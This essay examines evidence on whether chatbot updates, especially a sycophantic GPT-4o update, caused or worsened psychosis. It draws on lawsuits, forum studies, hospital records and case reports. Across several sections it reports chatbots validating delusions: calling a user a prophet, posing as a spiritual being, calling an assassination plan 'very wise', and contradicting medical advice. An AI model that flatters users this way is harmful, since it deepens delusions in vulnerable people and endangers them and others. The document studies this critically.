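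The plaintiffs' dates also suggest that the April update was not the main cause. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* reports that Lines describes a delusion lasting weeks, so the April update could have been live for only part of that time. IBTimes UK reports on a suit over Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025, two months after the rollback. Her mother's lawyers count about 41 messages expressing suicidal thoughts from January 2024 onwards, a period that begins four months before GPT-4o's release.

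### Do the cases start at the right time?

Of the 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, Morrin and colleagues found an onset date in 86 (33 first-hand and 53 second-hand). Most of these dates fall in the second and third quarters of 2025, and the April update came near the start of that period. This timing seems at first to support the idea that something changed that spring.

But HH was live for about five of the 183 days in those two quarters. If all 86 cases had begun then, spread evenly, the number starting while HH was live would be:

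*86 × 5 ÷ 183 ≈ 2.3*

Suppose instead that HH had made new cases ten times as common on those five days. They would then count for as much as 50 ordinary days, and their share of the cases would be:

*50 ÷ (178 + 50) ≈ 22%*

Even an effect this strong would leave more than three-quarters of the cases unexplained. The reports can't show whether such a spike occurred, because they give only the month when the harm began.

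The update could also have had delayed effects. A man whom ChatGPT called a genius on 26 April might not have become noticeably deluded until June, when the less sycophantic GG was building on the same idea. Such a delay would make HH more important than its five days suggest. But a delay of unknown length makes the theory hard to test, since almost any case from the following months would fit it.

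#### Other things that changed in 2025

Morrin and colleagues point out that cross-chat memory also arrived in April, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of sycophancy. HH included changes to memory, so even a perfect study of the update would measure their combined effect. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

ChatGPT was also gaining users, so the number of cases would be expected to rise even if the risk to each user stayed the same. To detect a change in risk, researchers would have to divide each month's cases by the number of people using the chatbot that month, and preferably by the number using it for long personal conversations.

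Publicity could also have produced part of the cluster. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a Rolling Stone article from May 2025 as the earliest press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT, and several large newspapers followed with their own reports. A woman whose brother became deluded in June 2025 could have read about a similar case that week and suspected his chatbot, whereas in 2024 she might have blamed stress.

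The form favoured recent cases. It opened on 7 August 2025, and the researchers' data end in early February 2026. Suppose 100 people fall ill every quarter, but only 5% of those from late 2024 find the form, compared with 30% of those from mid-2025. Reported cases would rise from five a quarter to 30. Cases from the last weeks of the data would also be scarce, because families often need time to recognise what is happening. We would therefore expect reported cases to peak among people who fell ill shortly before or after the form opened, even if no update had any effect.

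The dates are also imprecise. On the form for relatives and friends, the only question about timing was "When did this happen?" One person might answer with the month of the first odd remark, and another with the month of the hospital admission. If these were four months apart, the same illness could count as starting before the April update or well after it.

Potentially disempowering conversations with Claude rose around June 2025. Claude's users never received OpenAI's update, so this rise suggests that some of the change was not specific to ChatGPT, although it doesn't show that illness rose too.

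#### One man's timeline

Dates within a single case can be more informative, because the person stays the same while the product changes. Soha's Vietnamese report *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ảo giác từ ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by John Jacquez, who had kept his schizoaffective disorder under control from 2019 to 2024. In September 2024 he told ChatGPT about a cosmological theory, and it agreed enthusiastically. He says things got much worse in April 2025, after the memory update, when the chatbot presented itself as a spiritual being called Amari and called him a prophet. He began to doubt it in August, when GPT-5 replied more coolly.

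He got worse after one change and better after another, as we would expect if the product mattered. But the delusional theory came seven months before the April changes, so they could have made it worse but could not have caused it. He had also spent four weeks in hospital and read about other people's experiences, either of which could have helped him recover.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

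Dai and colleagues looked for changes over a much longer period. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program identified 128 recurring features in the text without a preset list. The researchers removed features that were too general, too rare, or about images and product launches, which left 86. An AI model then labelled which of these each post contained, and the researchers calculated the daily share of posts with each feature, averaged over 30 days.

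They described each trend with a line that can bend only when OpenAI releases a major model or feature:

*share at time t = starting share + sum of [change in slope × days since release]*

The sum covers 12 release dates, and each release adds zero before its date. To check that a bend didn't depend on a few posts, the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of them.

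| Subject of the post | Share in January 2023 | Later share | Stable change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | 13 May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025 peak) | 13 May 2024 |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025 peak) | 30 July 2024 |
| Long poetic text written by AI | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025 peak) | 30 July 2024 |
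| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025 peak) | None |

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and a more natural voice mode on 30 July. Posts about therapy and attachment therefore began to rise almost a year before the sycophantic update. This is strong evidence that the update did not start the emotional use of ChatGPT, at least among people who post on this forum.

Four of the five subjects peaked in April 2025. HH or cross-chat memory may have encouraged attachment, or people may have been posting strange replies because the update had become a joke online. The monthly data don't show which explanation is right, or even whether the posts came before or after 24 April.

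#### Why the bend in May 2024 may not be GPT-4o's doing

The method assumes that a subject's share stays level until a release changes it. If people had slowly become more comfortable discussing their feelings with a machine, the line could only show this as the effect of a release. The line can also bend only on release dates, so a trend that turned in mid-June 2024 would have to appear to turn on 13 May or 30 July, the nearest dates on the list. A fairer test would let the line bend on any day and check whether the best fit still had a bend on 13 May. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with 12 random dates and check how often those seemed to matter.

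Besides changing the model's personality, GPT-4o's release may have changed who used ChatGPT, because OpenAI made the model available to people who didn't pay. OpenAI had also introduced an earlier form of memory in April 2024, just before the trends changed direction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of related releases are hard to separate, and they make no formal causal claim. But they find it striking that so many emotional subjects changed direction in the same few months.

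The other limitation is that people write about what seems worth mentioning, so a subject's share of posts can rise because it is more common or because it feels more important. Emotional use is also not the same as harm. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were also personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The fourfold rise in posts about therapy therefore includes many by people who believed that ChatGPT had helped them.

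The study is more convincing as evidence that OpenAI could have noticed the change sooner. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that compares new posts with older ones and raises an alert when a subject has clearly become more common. It would have raised an alert about the therapy posts by 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. However, the researchers chose that subject knowing what happened later, and the same test raised no alert when they used an early, cruder definition of it. An alert would not have established harm, but OpenAI could have investigated it using the conversations themselves, which it had access to.

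### When a familiar model disappears

Changing a model can also hurt people by taking away something they have come to rely on. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After complaints, it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT in the week after GPT-5's release, more than five times the usual rate. Of these, 1,332 complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and 406 of those complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. OpenAI had classed only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as emotional or about companionship. The two percentages measure different things, and upset people are especially likely to post, but the gap shows that a small part of the product's use can matter a lot to the people concerned.

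Of the 406 posts, the researchers had already labelled 164 as being about therapy or companionship. They found the other 242 by searching for narrower themes, such as grief over a deleted chat or criticism of emotional limits on models. Someone can object to those limits without having lost a companion. The stricter count of 164 is 12% of complaints.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used forum posts, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews to study people who had close relationships with chatbots. Participants found changes the companies made, such as new restrictions or the removal of a model, more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to recreate their companion's behaviour, and others moved it to another company's chatbot. Because the researchers recruited people from companion communities, the results describe committed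 users and can't show how common such distress is.

#### A study of 19 disruptions

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a proper interrupted time series in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended an AI companion, and had enough data to analyse 19. The data were about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The researchers used programs trained on mental health forums to estimate how many posts and comments showed signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

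The researchers then modelled each day's figure as follows:

*expected level = baseline + earlier trend + background changes + jump at the event + change in slope afterwards*

The estimates of background changes come from forums about films, general mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If an election raised anxiety everywhere in the same week, anxiety should also rise in these comparison forums, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's contribution would be smaller. This is an advantage over the r/ChatGPT study, which had no comparison forums.

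Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately when AI companions changed, and grief became more intense. The jump in suicidal expression, loneliness and depression was larger when a company removed or restricted something that had supported the relationship. Do and colleagues put GPT-4o's removal in this higher-risk group. They put the April update in the lower-risk group because people could still use the same model. Their coding concerns the loss of a companion, so it can't be used to judge whether a sycophantic companion makes people deluded.

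The study's design could exaggerate the distress in two ways. It included a change only if the change cut off access completely or provoked a documented negative reaction, so changes that users accepted calmly were less likely to be included. It also measured distress across forums rather than in individual users. If 1,000 contented users post nothing after an update and 100 upset users arrive to complain, the forum will show more distress even if nobody's mental health has changed.

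#### Complaints about Character.AI

App reviews have the same weakness, and they are less specific. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time. Average ratings rose and fell between versions, and the falls were often larger. The 53,927 one- and two-star reviews mostly concerned content filters, login problems, advertising, technical faults and worsening replies from the characters. A small subset mentioned addiction or damage to mental health.

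Some of the changes in ratings between versions are probably due to chance. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.3 stars as a "shock", although the average change between versions was about 0.3. If two equally good versions had 50 reviews each and individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 stars, their averages would differ by at least 0.3 about a third of the time. A company can also change the model on its own computers without releasing a new app, so app versions do not necessarily match model versions. A reviewer who complains of addiction after an update may have been addicted for months, so the date of the review does not show when the harm began.

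#### Distress at the change or harm from the old model?

Grief over GPT-4o does not by itself show whether the model was good for people or had made them dependent, since either could lead them to grieve. A man might miss a chatbot because it helped him through a divorce, or because he had stopped talking to anyone else.

The timing of symptoms is more useful than their strength:

| | While the old model is available | First two weeks after removal | Several months later |
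|---|---|---|---|
| People are upset by the loss | No extra symptoms | More symptoms | Symptoms fade |
| The old model was causing harm | Extra symptoms | Uncertain | Fewer symptoms than before |

Removing a sycophantic model might both upset thousands of people for a week and help a few hundred others recover from delusions over the following months. A study that ended after 14 days would record only the distress and make the removal look harmful. Do and colleagues can therefore show that distress follows abrupt changes, but not whether users are better or worse off in the long run.

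GPT-4o's removal was also incomplete. Paying subscribers soon had it back, and software developers could still use versions of it after February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were making their own replacements. The new product also changed. Kirgis and colleagues report that Altman later said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now safely relax most of those restrictions. The people most attached to GPT-4o were probably the most likely to find a way to keep it, so researchers who assumed that everyone lost it in August would be wrong about the users who matter most.

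### What a convincing test would need

The April update reached everyone within two days, which left almost no time when similar people were using different versions. A staggered rollout would create that time. Suppose a company gives an update to a random half of its users on 1 May and to the rest on 1 June, and researchers count psychiatric emergency visits per 100,000 users. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

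| Group | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated on 1 May | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| Updated on 1 June | 18 | 22 | 25 |

A simple before-and-after comparison of the first group would blame the update for six extra visits in May. But visits also rose by four in the group that didn't yet have it, perhaps because of press coverage or the time of year. The update's estimated effect is the difference:

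*(26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2 extra visits per 100,000 users*

In June the second group gets the update, and its visits rise by three while the first group's rise by one, so the difference is again two. Finding the same difference on two dates makes a coincidence less likely, although real figures would also need margins of error.

To tell whether an update caused harm, researchers would have to know which version each person used, on which days and for how long. Companies have this information, but a clinician might at most have written "uses ChatGPT" in a patient's medical record. Linking the two would require patients' consent. A clinician would also need to establish when the first symptoms appeared, because someone admitted to hospital in June may have become ill in March. Researchers should track diagnoses, admissions and lasting symptoms for months. Otherwise people who are briefly angry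 about an update would count the same as people who develop psychosis.

OpenAI has already run a small experiment of this kind, an A/B test in which some users got the HH update before its launch while others kept the old version. If it assigned people at random, the two groups were comparable. But OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and how often people used ChatGPT, and users who were becoming absorbed in a delusion could have improved all three. If the company still has the conversations, it could use the system it built later to search them for signs of psychosis or mania.

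How much that would show depends on how many people took part. If each group had 100,000 users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% a week implies that about 70 people using the old version would show such signs in a week. If HH raised the risk by a fifth, about 84 people in the HH group would show them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If HH doubled the risk, the number would be about 140, and OpenAI could almost certainly detect the increase.

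## Does the user's own vulnerability explain the cases?

Hundreds of millions of people used the same few models in 2025 and very few of them became deluded, so something about the person must help determine who comes to harm. Sceptics go further and suspect that most people in the published cases would have fallen ill even without a chatbot.

### Old delusions about new machines

People have had delusions about technology for more than two centuries. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, cite an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885, another patient described tormentors who used a machine to put disturbing pictures into his head. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that later patients believed messages on the radio, on television and online were meant for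 them. Carlbring and Andersson see the chatbot cases as familiar illnesses in a modern form.

Nielsen and Osler draw on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the content of an experience (what it is about) and its form (what kind of experience it is). A man with schizophrenia and a woman with Alzheimer's disease can both be certain that the neighbours are spying on them, but they have different illnesses and may need different treatment. Two patients who believe that ChatGPT is a god may likewise have little in common medically, and their delusions may be about ChatGPT only because they fell ill in the 2020s.

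Sceptics also argue that people who are becoming ill seek out chatbots. Diel and colleagues note that patients in a first episode of psychosis often type questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines, and can now ask a chatbot instead. Heavy chatbot use could then be an early sign of the illness. Many young people would also be using a chatbot when they fell ill even if it had no effect on them. Psychosis most often begins at around ages 18 to 21, and Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans in that age group use generative AI for mental health advice.

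The third argument is that nobody has found a clear rise in psychosis. John Torous, who specialises in treating it, told the Harvard Gazette that press reports had led him to expect a wave of patients, but that it never came. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, we might expect significantly more cases in clinics.

The available population data are too old to test this properly. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) summarises a study of 12.2 million people in Ontario. Between 1997 and 2023, the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 but stayed level or fell among those aged 21 to 50. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain most of that rise. The study also compared generations, but the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed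 with psychosis* notes that the study's cumulative estimates miss some older people who fell ill young and had no further contact with the health system.

Emergency visits followed different patterns. Truveta's *Exploring mental health-related emergency department visits* (2024) found that visits related to schizophrenia peaked in 2020 in the American records it analysed. *Evolving sex-specific trends in mental health-related emergency department visits (2010–2023)* found that in 643 French hospitals, visits for non-affective psychotic disorders, such as schizophrenia, had been increasing among men relative to women since 2016. None of these sources covers 2025, when most of the publicised cases began. They show that rates of psychosis can change considerably without chatbots, so a rise after 2025 would not by itself prove that chatbots were responsible.

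### A medium that answers

Torous still thinks chatbots differ from television. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but he can't say that about a chatbot, which does respond to what the patient writes.

A viewer who believes a newsreader is sending her secret messages has to work out their meaning alone, because the newsreader says the same words to everyone. But if she asks a chatbot whether the newsreader's red tie was a signal to her, it can agree, suggest what the signal meant and connect it to something she said about her brother last week. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this interactivity may change the risk, though they don't consider the illness new. In tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom*, the Oxford researcher Dominic Oliver warns that something that replies and tries to build a relationship could speed up a person's decline.

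Nielsen and Osler, though sceptical of the label, propose a further difference called "existential drift". Other people help us keep hold of a shared reality because they see things from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no position of its own but can seem to have one, so a person might feel that they are still checking their ideas with somebody else while their view of the world becomes increasingly private. This could happen before they have any definite delusion. The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has yet measured existential drift in chatbot users.

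These differences make it plausible that chatbots are riskier than television for some people, but they don't show that more people have fallen ill as a result.

### Why a trigger is still a cause

Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, says that psychosis often starts when a triggering event meets an underlying vulnerability. The event might be a first experience with a strong drug or the end of a relationship. An invented example shows what would happen if chatbots worked in the same way. The figures are first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year:

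| | No intense chatbot use | Intense chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Less vulnerable people | 10 | 10 |
| Vulnerable people | 200 | 400 |

Here the chatbot has no effect on most people but doubles the risk for those who are vulnerable. The chatbot and the vulnerability are both causes of the extra 200 episodes, because those episodes would not have happened if either had been absent.

If we looked into the histories of those extra patients, we would find that all of them were vulnerable. Finding risk factors in the published cases is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was harmless.

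The example also shows why clinics might not notice an effect. Suppose that one person in ten is vulnerable, and that 2% of people in each group use chatbots intensively. The rates for the whole population are:

*without the chatbot's effect: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per 100,000*

*with it: 29 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 200 = 29.4 per 100,000*

The total rises by only 1.4%. Among teenagers and young adults in Ontario, a 60% rise over 26 years works out at about 1.8% a year, so a 1.4% increase could easily go unnoticed. The absence of a wave of cases is evidence against a large effect on many people, but it is little evidence either way about a serious effect on a few.

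### Patients in their first episode

The best clinical evidence on who is vulnerable comes from the Vanderbilt study of medical records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026 for words related to AI. The records covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters read the notes to remove accidental matches. This left 73 patients in three groups:

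| What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| A delusion involving AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues called the first group "AI psychosis". Its 28 members were 0.013% of all patients who received mental health care. That total includes people with depression, anxiety and other conditions, and people who never used a chatbot, so 0.013% is not the risk for a chatbot user or for someone with psychosis.

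OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell (0.07% of weekly users), while Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt counted patients whose notes described harmful chatbot use. The two figures are therefore barely comparable, though Bergson and colleagues say they converge.

Of the identified patients, 61% were in a first episode. We can't calculate first-episode patients' risk of this problem from the paper, because it doesn't report how many of them Vanderbilt treated.

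The study's definition of a case is a more serious problem. Patients entered the "AI psychosis" group only if the raters concluded from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, so the study can't test whether it did. The difference between the groups could also come partly from how clinicians take notes. When a young man first develops psychosis, a doctor may ask his family what changed in recent months and write down that he was always talking to ChatGPT, but when a woman with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, the doctor may ask about her medication and never learn about the chatbot.

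Someone having a first episode may already have been unwell. Bergson and colleagues defined a first episode as the first time a patient sought or received psychiatric care for psychotic symptoms, which may have begun much earlier. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 12 had not, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients must have had an earlier admission, presumably for another problem.

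The researchers also used categories from Torous and his colleagues to judge what part the chatbot had played. They classed it as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in only three. So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, the raters did not think a chatbot had made a healthy person ill. The rating system has not been clinically validated, and the raters agreed on 83.3% of these judgements before a third person settled the rest.

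Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested to Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are especially at risk because their experiences are confusing and they are "hungry for answers". If she is right, the illness leads them to use chatbots heavily, as the sceptics say, but the chatbots then make the illness worse. The sceptics would therefore be wrong to conclude that heavy use did no harm.

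The Vanderbilt clinicians began the study because they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, whereas Torous saw no wave in Boston. Both impressions fit the numbers. Twenty-eight patients in about 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so many psychiatrists there may never have seen such a patient.

The timing of the cases weakly suggests that the model mattered. Twenty-four of the 28 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, when an even spread over the study period would have put about 16 after that date. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were also growing.

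### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Hospital records leave out people who have symptoms but no diagnosis. Some of them took part in Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, the survey that linked very frequent AI use to psychosis-like experiences. Its participants were Americans aged 18 to 25, and anyone who scored at least 20 for distress on its psychosis questionnaire went into the elevated-risk group.

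Of the 846 participants who had used generative AI, 241 were at elevated risk and 605 were at low risk. The researchers asked whether they agreed with 16 statements about AI, including these:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
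| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| AI can reveal that I am a special or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

Across the 16 statements, agreement ranged from 13.3% to 30.7% in the elevated-risk group and from 2.8% to 14.7% in the low-risk group. Some statements describe beliefs about AI, while others describe using it to support a suspicion. The last one in the table could simply be a political opinion. Nobody examined the participants' conversations, so we don't know whether a chatbot gave them "facts" about their enemies or they read this into an ordinary reply.

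The two questionnaires also overlap. Someone who feels that others are plotting against them will score higher on a test of psychosis risk and may agree more readily that AI is part of the plot. The two scores would then correlate even if chatbots had never influenced anyone's beliefs.

People at elevated risk were also more likely than the low-risk group to think of AI as a therapist (46.5% vs. 22.0%) or a friend (50.6% vs. 28.9%). They used it more often, but were not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than half an hour.

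We can use these figures to estimate how far selection alone could mislead a study of heavy use. Suppose that chatbots are harmless and that psychosis develops only in the elevated-risk group, at the same rate however often people use AI. Of the 113 participants who used AI several times a day, 53 were at elevated risk. Of the 732 who used it less, 188 were. The frequent users' risk of psychosis, relative to the others', would be:

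*(53 ÷ 113) ÷ (188 ÷ 732) ≈ 1.8*

A study could therefore find 80% more psychosis among frequent users even if AI had no effect. Adjusting for risk would remove this error, but researchers would need to measure risk before the heavy use began, or the adjustment might hide real harm. The survey measured both at once, so it can't show which came first, which researchers in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* call a "chicken and egg" problem.

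Being at elevated risk on this screen is also very different from being ill. The screen put 28% of the whole sample in that group, although only a tiny fraction of young adults develop psychosis in any year. Only a clinical assessment could show who is at high risk.

### Content, worsening and onset

People who disagree about whether vulnerability explains the cases often have different claims in mind. A chatbot might shape what a delusion is about, worsen or prolong an illness, or start one in a person who would have stayed well.

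The evidence that AI shapes the content of delusions is strong, and most sceptics accept it. This can happen without chatbot use, since 28 of the Vanderbilt patients had delusions involving AI but no record of having used a chatbot. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

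What a chatbot says can still matter a great deal, because people act on their beliefs. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Nielsen and Osler report that his chatbot "girlfriend" had told him his plan was "very wise". Even if he would have fallen ill anyway, he might not have gone to the castle without the chatbot.

There is moderate evidence that chatbots worsen or prolong illness. It includes the 18 Vanderbilt patients and the 11 people with worsening delusions in the Danish records study. In Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, Østergaard says that validation from chatbots appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions. Case reports describe how this might happen. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the chatbot contradicted medical advice.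 *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a young man who improved little on medication while spending more and more evenings with a chatbot.

A chatbot could also worsen an illness without confirming any belief. In another of Torous's examples, a person is managing an established illness well until a simulated romance with a chatbot keeps them awake and away from other people. The main weakness of the evidence is that it lacks a comparison with similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

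The evidence that chatbots start illnesses is the weakest. It comes mainly from the three Vanderbilt patients and individual accounts such as *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), whose patient had no earlier psychosis but had several risk factors. Torous thinks such cases are possible but very rare, and hard to prove from press reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia.

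Nielsen and Osler suggest that some of the sudden cases may instead be acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear quickly without any obvious trigger, last for days or weeks, and then clear up. Someone who developed this disorder while using a chatbot could look exactly like a healthy person whom the chatbot had made ill. Nielsen and Osler present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has properly diagnosed most of the people in the press reports.

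Some of these people may not have had a psychotic illness at all. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, distinguish four possibilities:

- a psychotic illness in which AI only supplies the subject of the delusions
- a psychosis that AI-related stress brings on in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held idea that a sycophantic chatbot reinforces, without reaching the threshold for psychosis
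- a mood disorder with psychotic symptoms that happen to involve AI

They say existing reports can't be used to tell these apart reliably. The distinction matters to the sceptical argument because a person with a strongly held but non-psychotic idea might have no particular vulnerability to psychosis and still lose a job or a marriage over it.

Morrin has said it is unclear whether chatbots can cause new psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability. Even if they can cause it only in vulnerable people, they could still start an illness. In Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, the psychiatrist Kwame McKenzie points out that many people with early signs of psychotic thinking never develop psychosis. A vulnerable person might therefore have stayed well for life without the chatbot.

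A chatbot might also make an illness start earlier. If a woman who would have become psychotic at 24 does so at 22, a one-year study would count her as an extra case, but a study that followed people to the age of 30 would not. She would still have lost two healthy years, in which she might have finished her degree.

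## How can a single case be attributed to a chatbot?

Even if chatbots sometimes start or worsen an illness, a psychiatrist or a jury still has to decide whether one did so in a particular person. Doctors face the same problem with side effects. A patient who gets a rash a week after starting an antibiotic may be reacting to the drug, or may have caught a virus. To judge which, doctors ask five questions:

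- Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug, and at a plausible interval?
- Could another illness or drug explain it?
- Did it improve when the patient stopped taking the drug?
- Did it return when the patient took the drug again?
- Is there a plausible way for the drug to produce it?

Drug safety centres turn the answers into categories using the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. These are the main ones:

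| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | None | Improves as pharmacology would predict |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Improves as a doctor might expect |
| Possible | Reasonable | Another illness or drug could explain it | Unclear or unknown |
| Unlikely | Improbable | Another explanation is plausible | Not needed |

A "certain" case must also involve a distinctive reaction, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a dose. Delusions have many possible causes, so no chatbot case could count as certain by this standard, even if the delusion returned every time the person resumed using the chatbot.

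The categories help doctors agree with one another, but they don't measure how much a drug contributed. In *Acute Psychosis and Dissociative Syndrome Following Binge Recreational Nitrous Oxide Use*, doctors used a similar points system, the Naranjo scale, to assess a woman who had taken nitrous oxide and MDMA and gone without sleep. Nitrous oxide scored 4, at the top of the "possible" range. Even with a blood marker of nitrous oxide's effects, the doctors couldn't identify it as the cause.

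A doctor who blames penicillin for an allergic reaction already knows from many earlier patients that penicillin can cause one. To establish a new side effect, the Uppsala centre typically needs several reports. According to WHO-UMC's *Clinical assessment*, it judges them together using the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength and consistency of the association. The general evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis is still weak, so attributing a case to a chatbot depends more on the details of that case.

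### What carries over from drugs to chatbots

The same questions about other causes and timing apply to a single case. Timing can rule a chatbot out as the cause of an illness. The young man described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas had a diagnosis of psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, though it could have helped to prolong it. In other cases the order is harder to establish, because a delusion may develop over weeks and the person may have used chatbots for years.

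What happens after someone stops using a chatbot is weaker evidence of cause than what happens after someone stops taking a drug. The body clears a drug at a fairly predictable rate, but a belief can outlast the conversation that produced it, so the chatbot may have caused a delusion that persists after use stops. If the delusion fades, the improvement may be due to something else that changed around the same time, such as medication or sleep.

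Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, and they couldn't ethically ask someone to resume a delusional conversation. People do go back to chatbots on their own, which can serve as an unplanned test, but the product may have changed by then. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a former GPT-4o user who returns to ChatGPT gets a different model.

Chatbots are easier to investigate than drugs in one respect, because a doctor can often read every reply the patient received but can't watch a drug act on the patient's brain.

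### The woman who looked for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy*, by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic.

After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had supposedly left online and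 told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy.

Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Three months later they returned, and she spent three more days in hospital. The chatbot was only one of several things that changed between these episodes:

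| Possible influence | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Severe | Medication for sleep as needed | Limited sleep during air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Reduced gradually | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Started | Stopped after discharge |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | Apparently not in use | GPT-5, which gave little encouragement |

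The timing alone makes the chatbot a plausible cause, because the patient used it intensively in the hours before she became ill, but she had already lost sleep by then. She also brought up the idea of an AI version of her brother herself, so the chatbot probably built on the belief rather than introducing it.

Ms A's symptoms could have had other causes. Long sleep loss can produce psychosis-like symptoms. Antidepressants can bring on mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her doctors had not ruled out that diagnosis. Stimulants may also have contributed. *Amphetamine-type stimulants in young adults with ADHD* cites a study of 221,846 people aged 13 to 25, in which new psychosis was 65% more common with amphetamine than with methylphenidate. Ms A was taking methylphenidate, the lower-risk drug, but the study didn't compare either drug with no treatment. She also described a longstanding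 tendency towards magical thinking.

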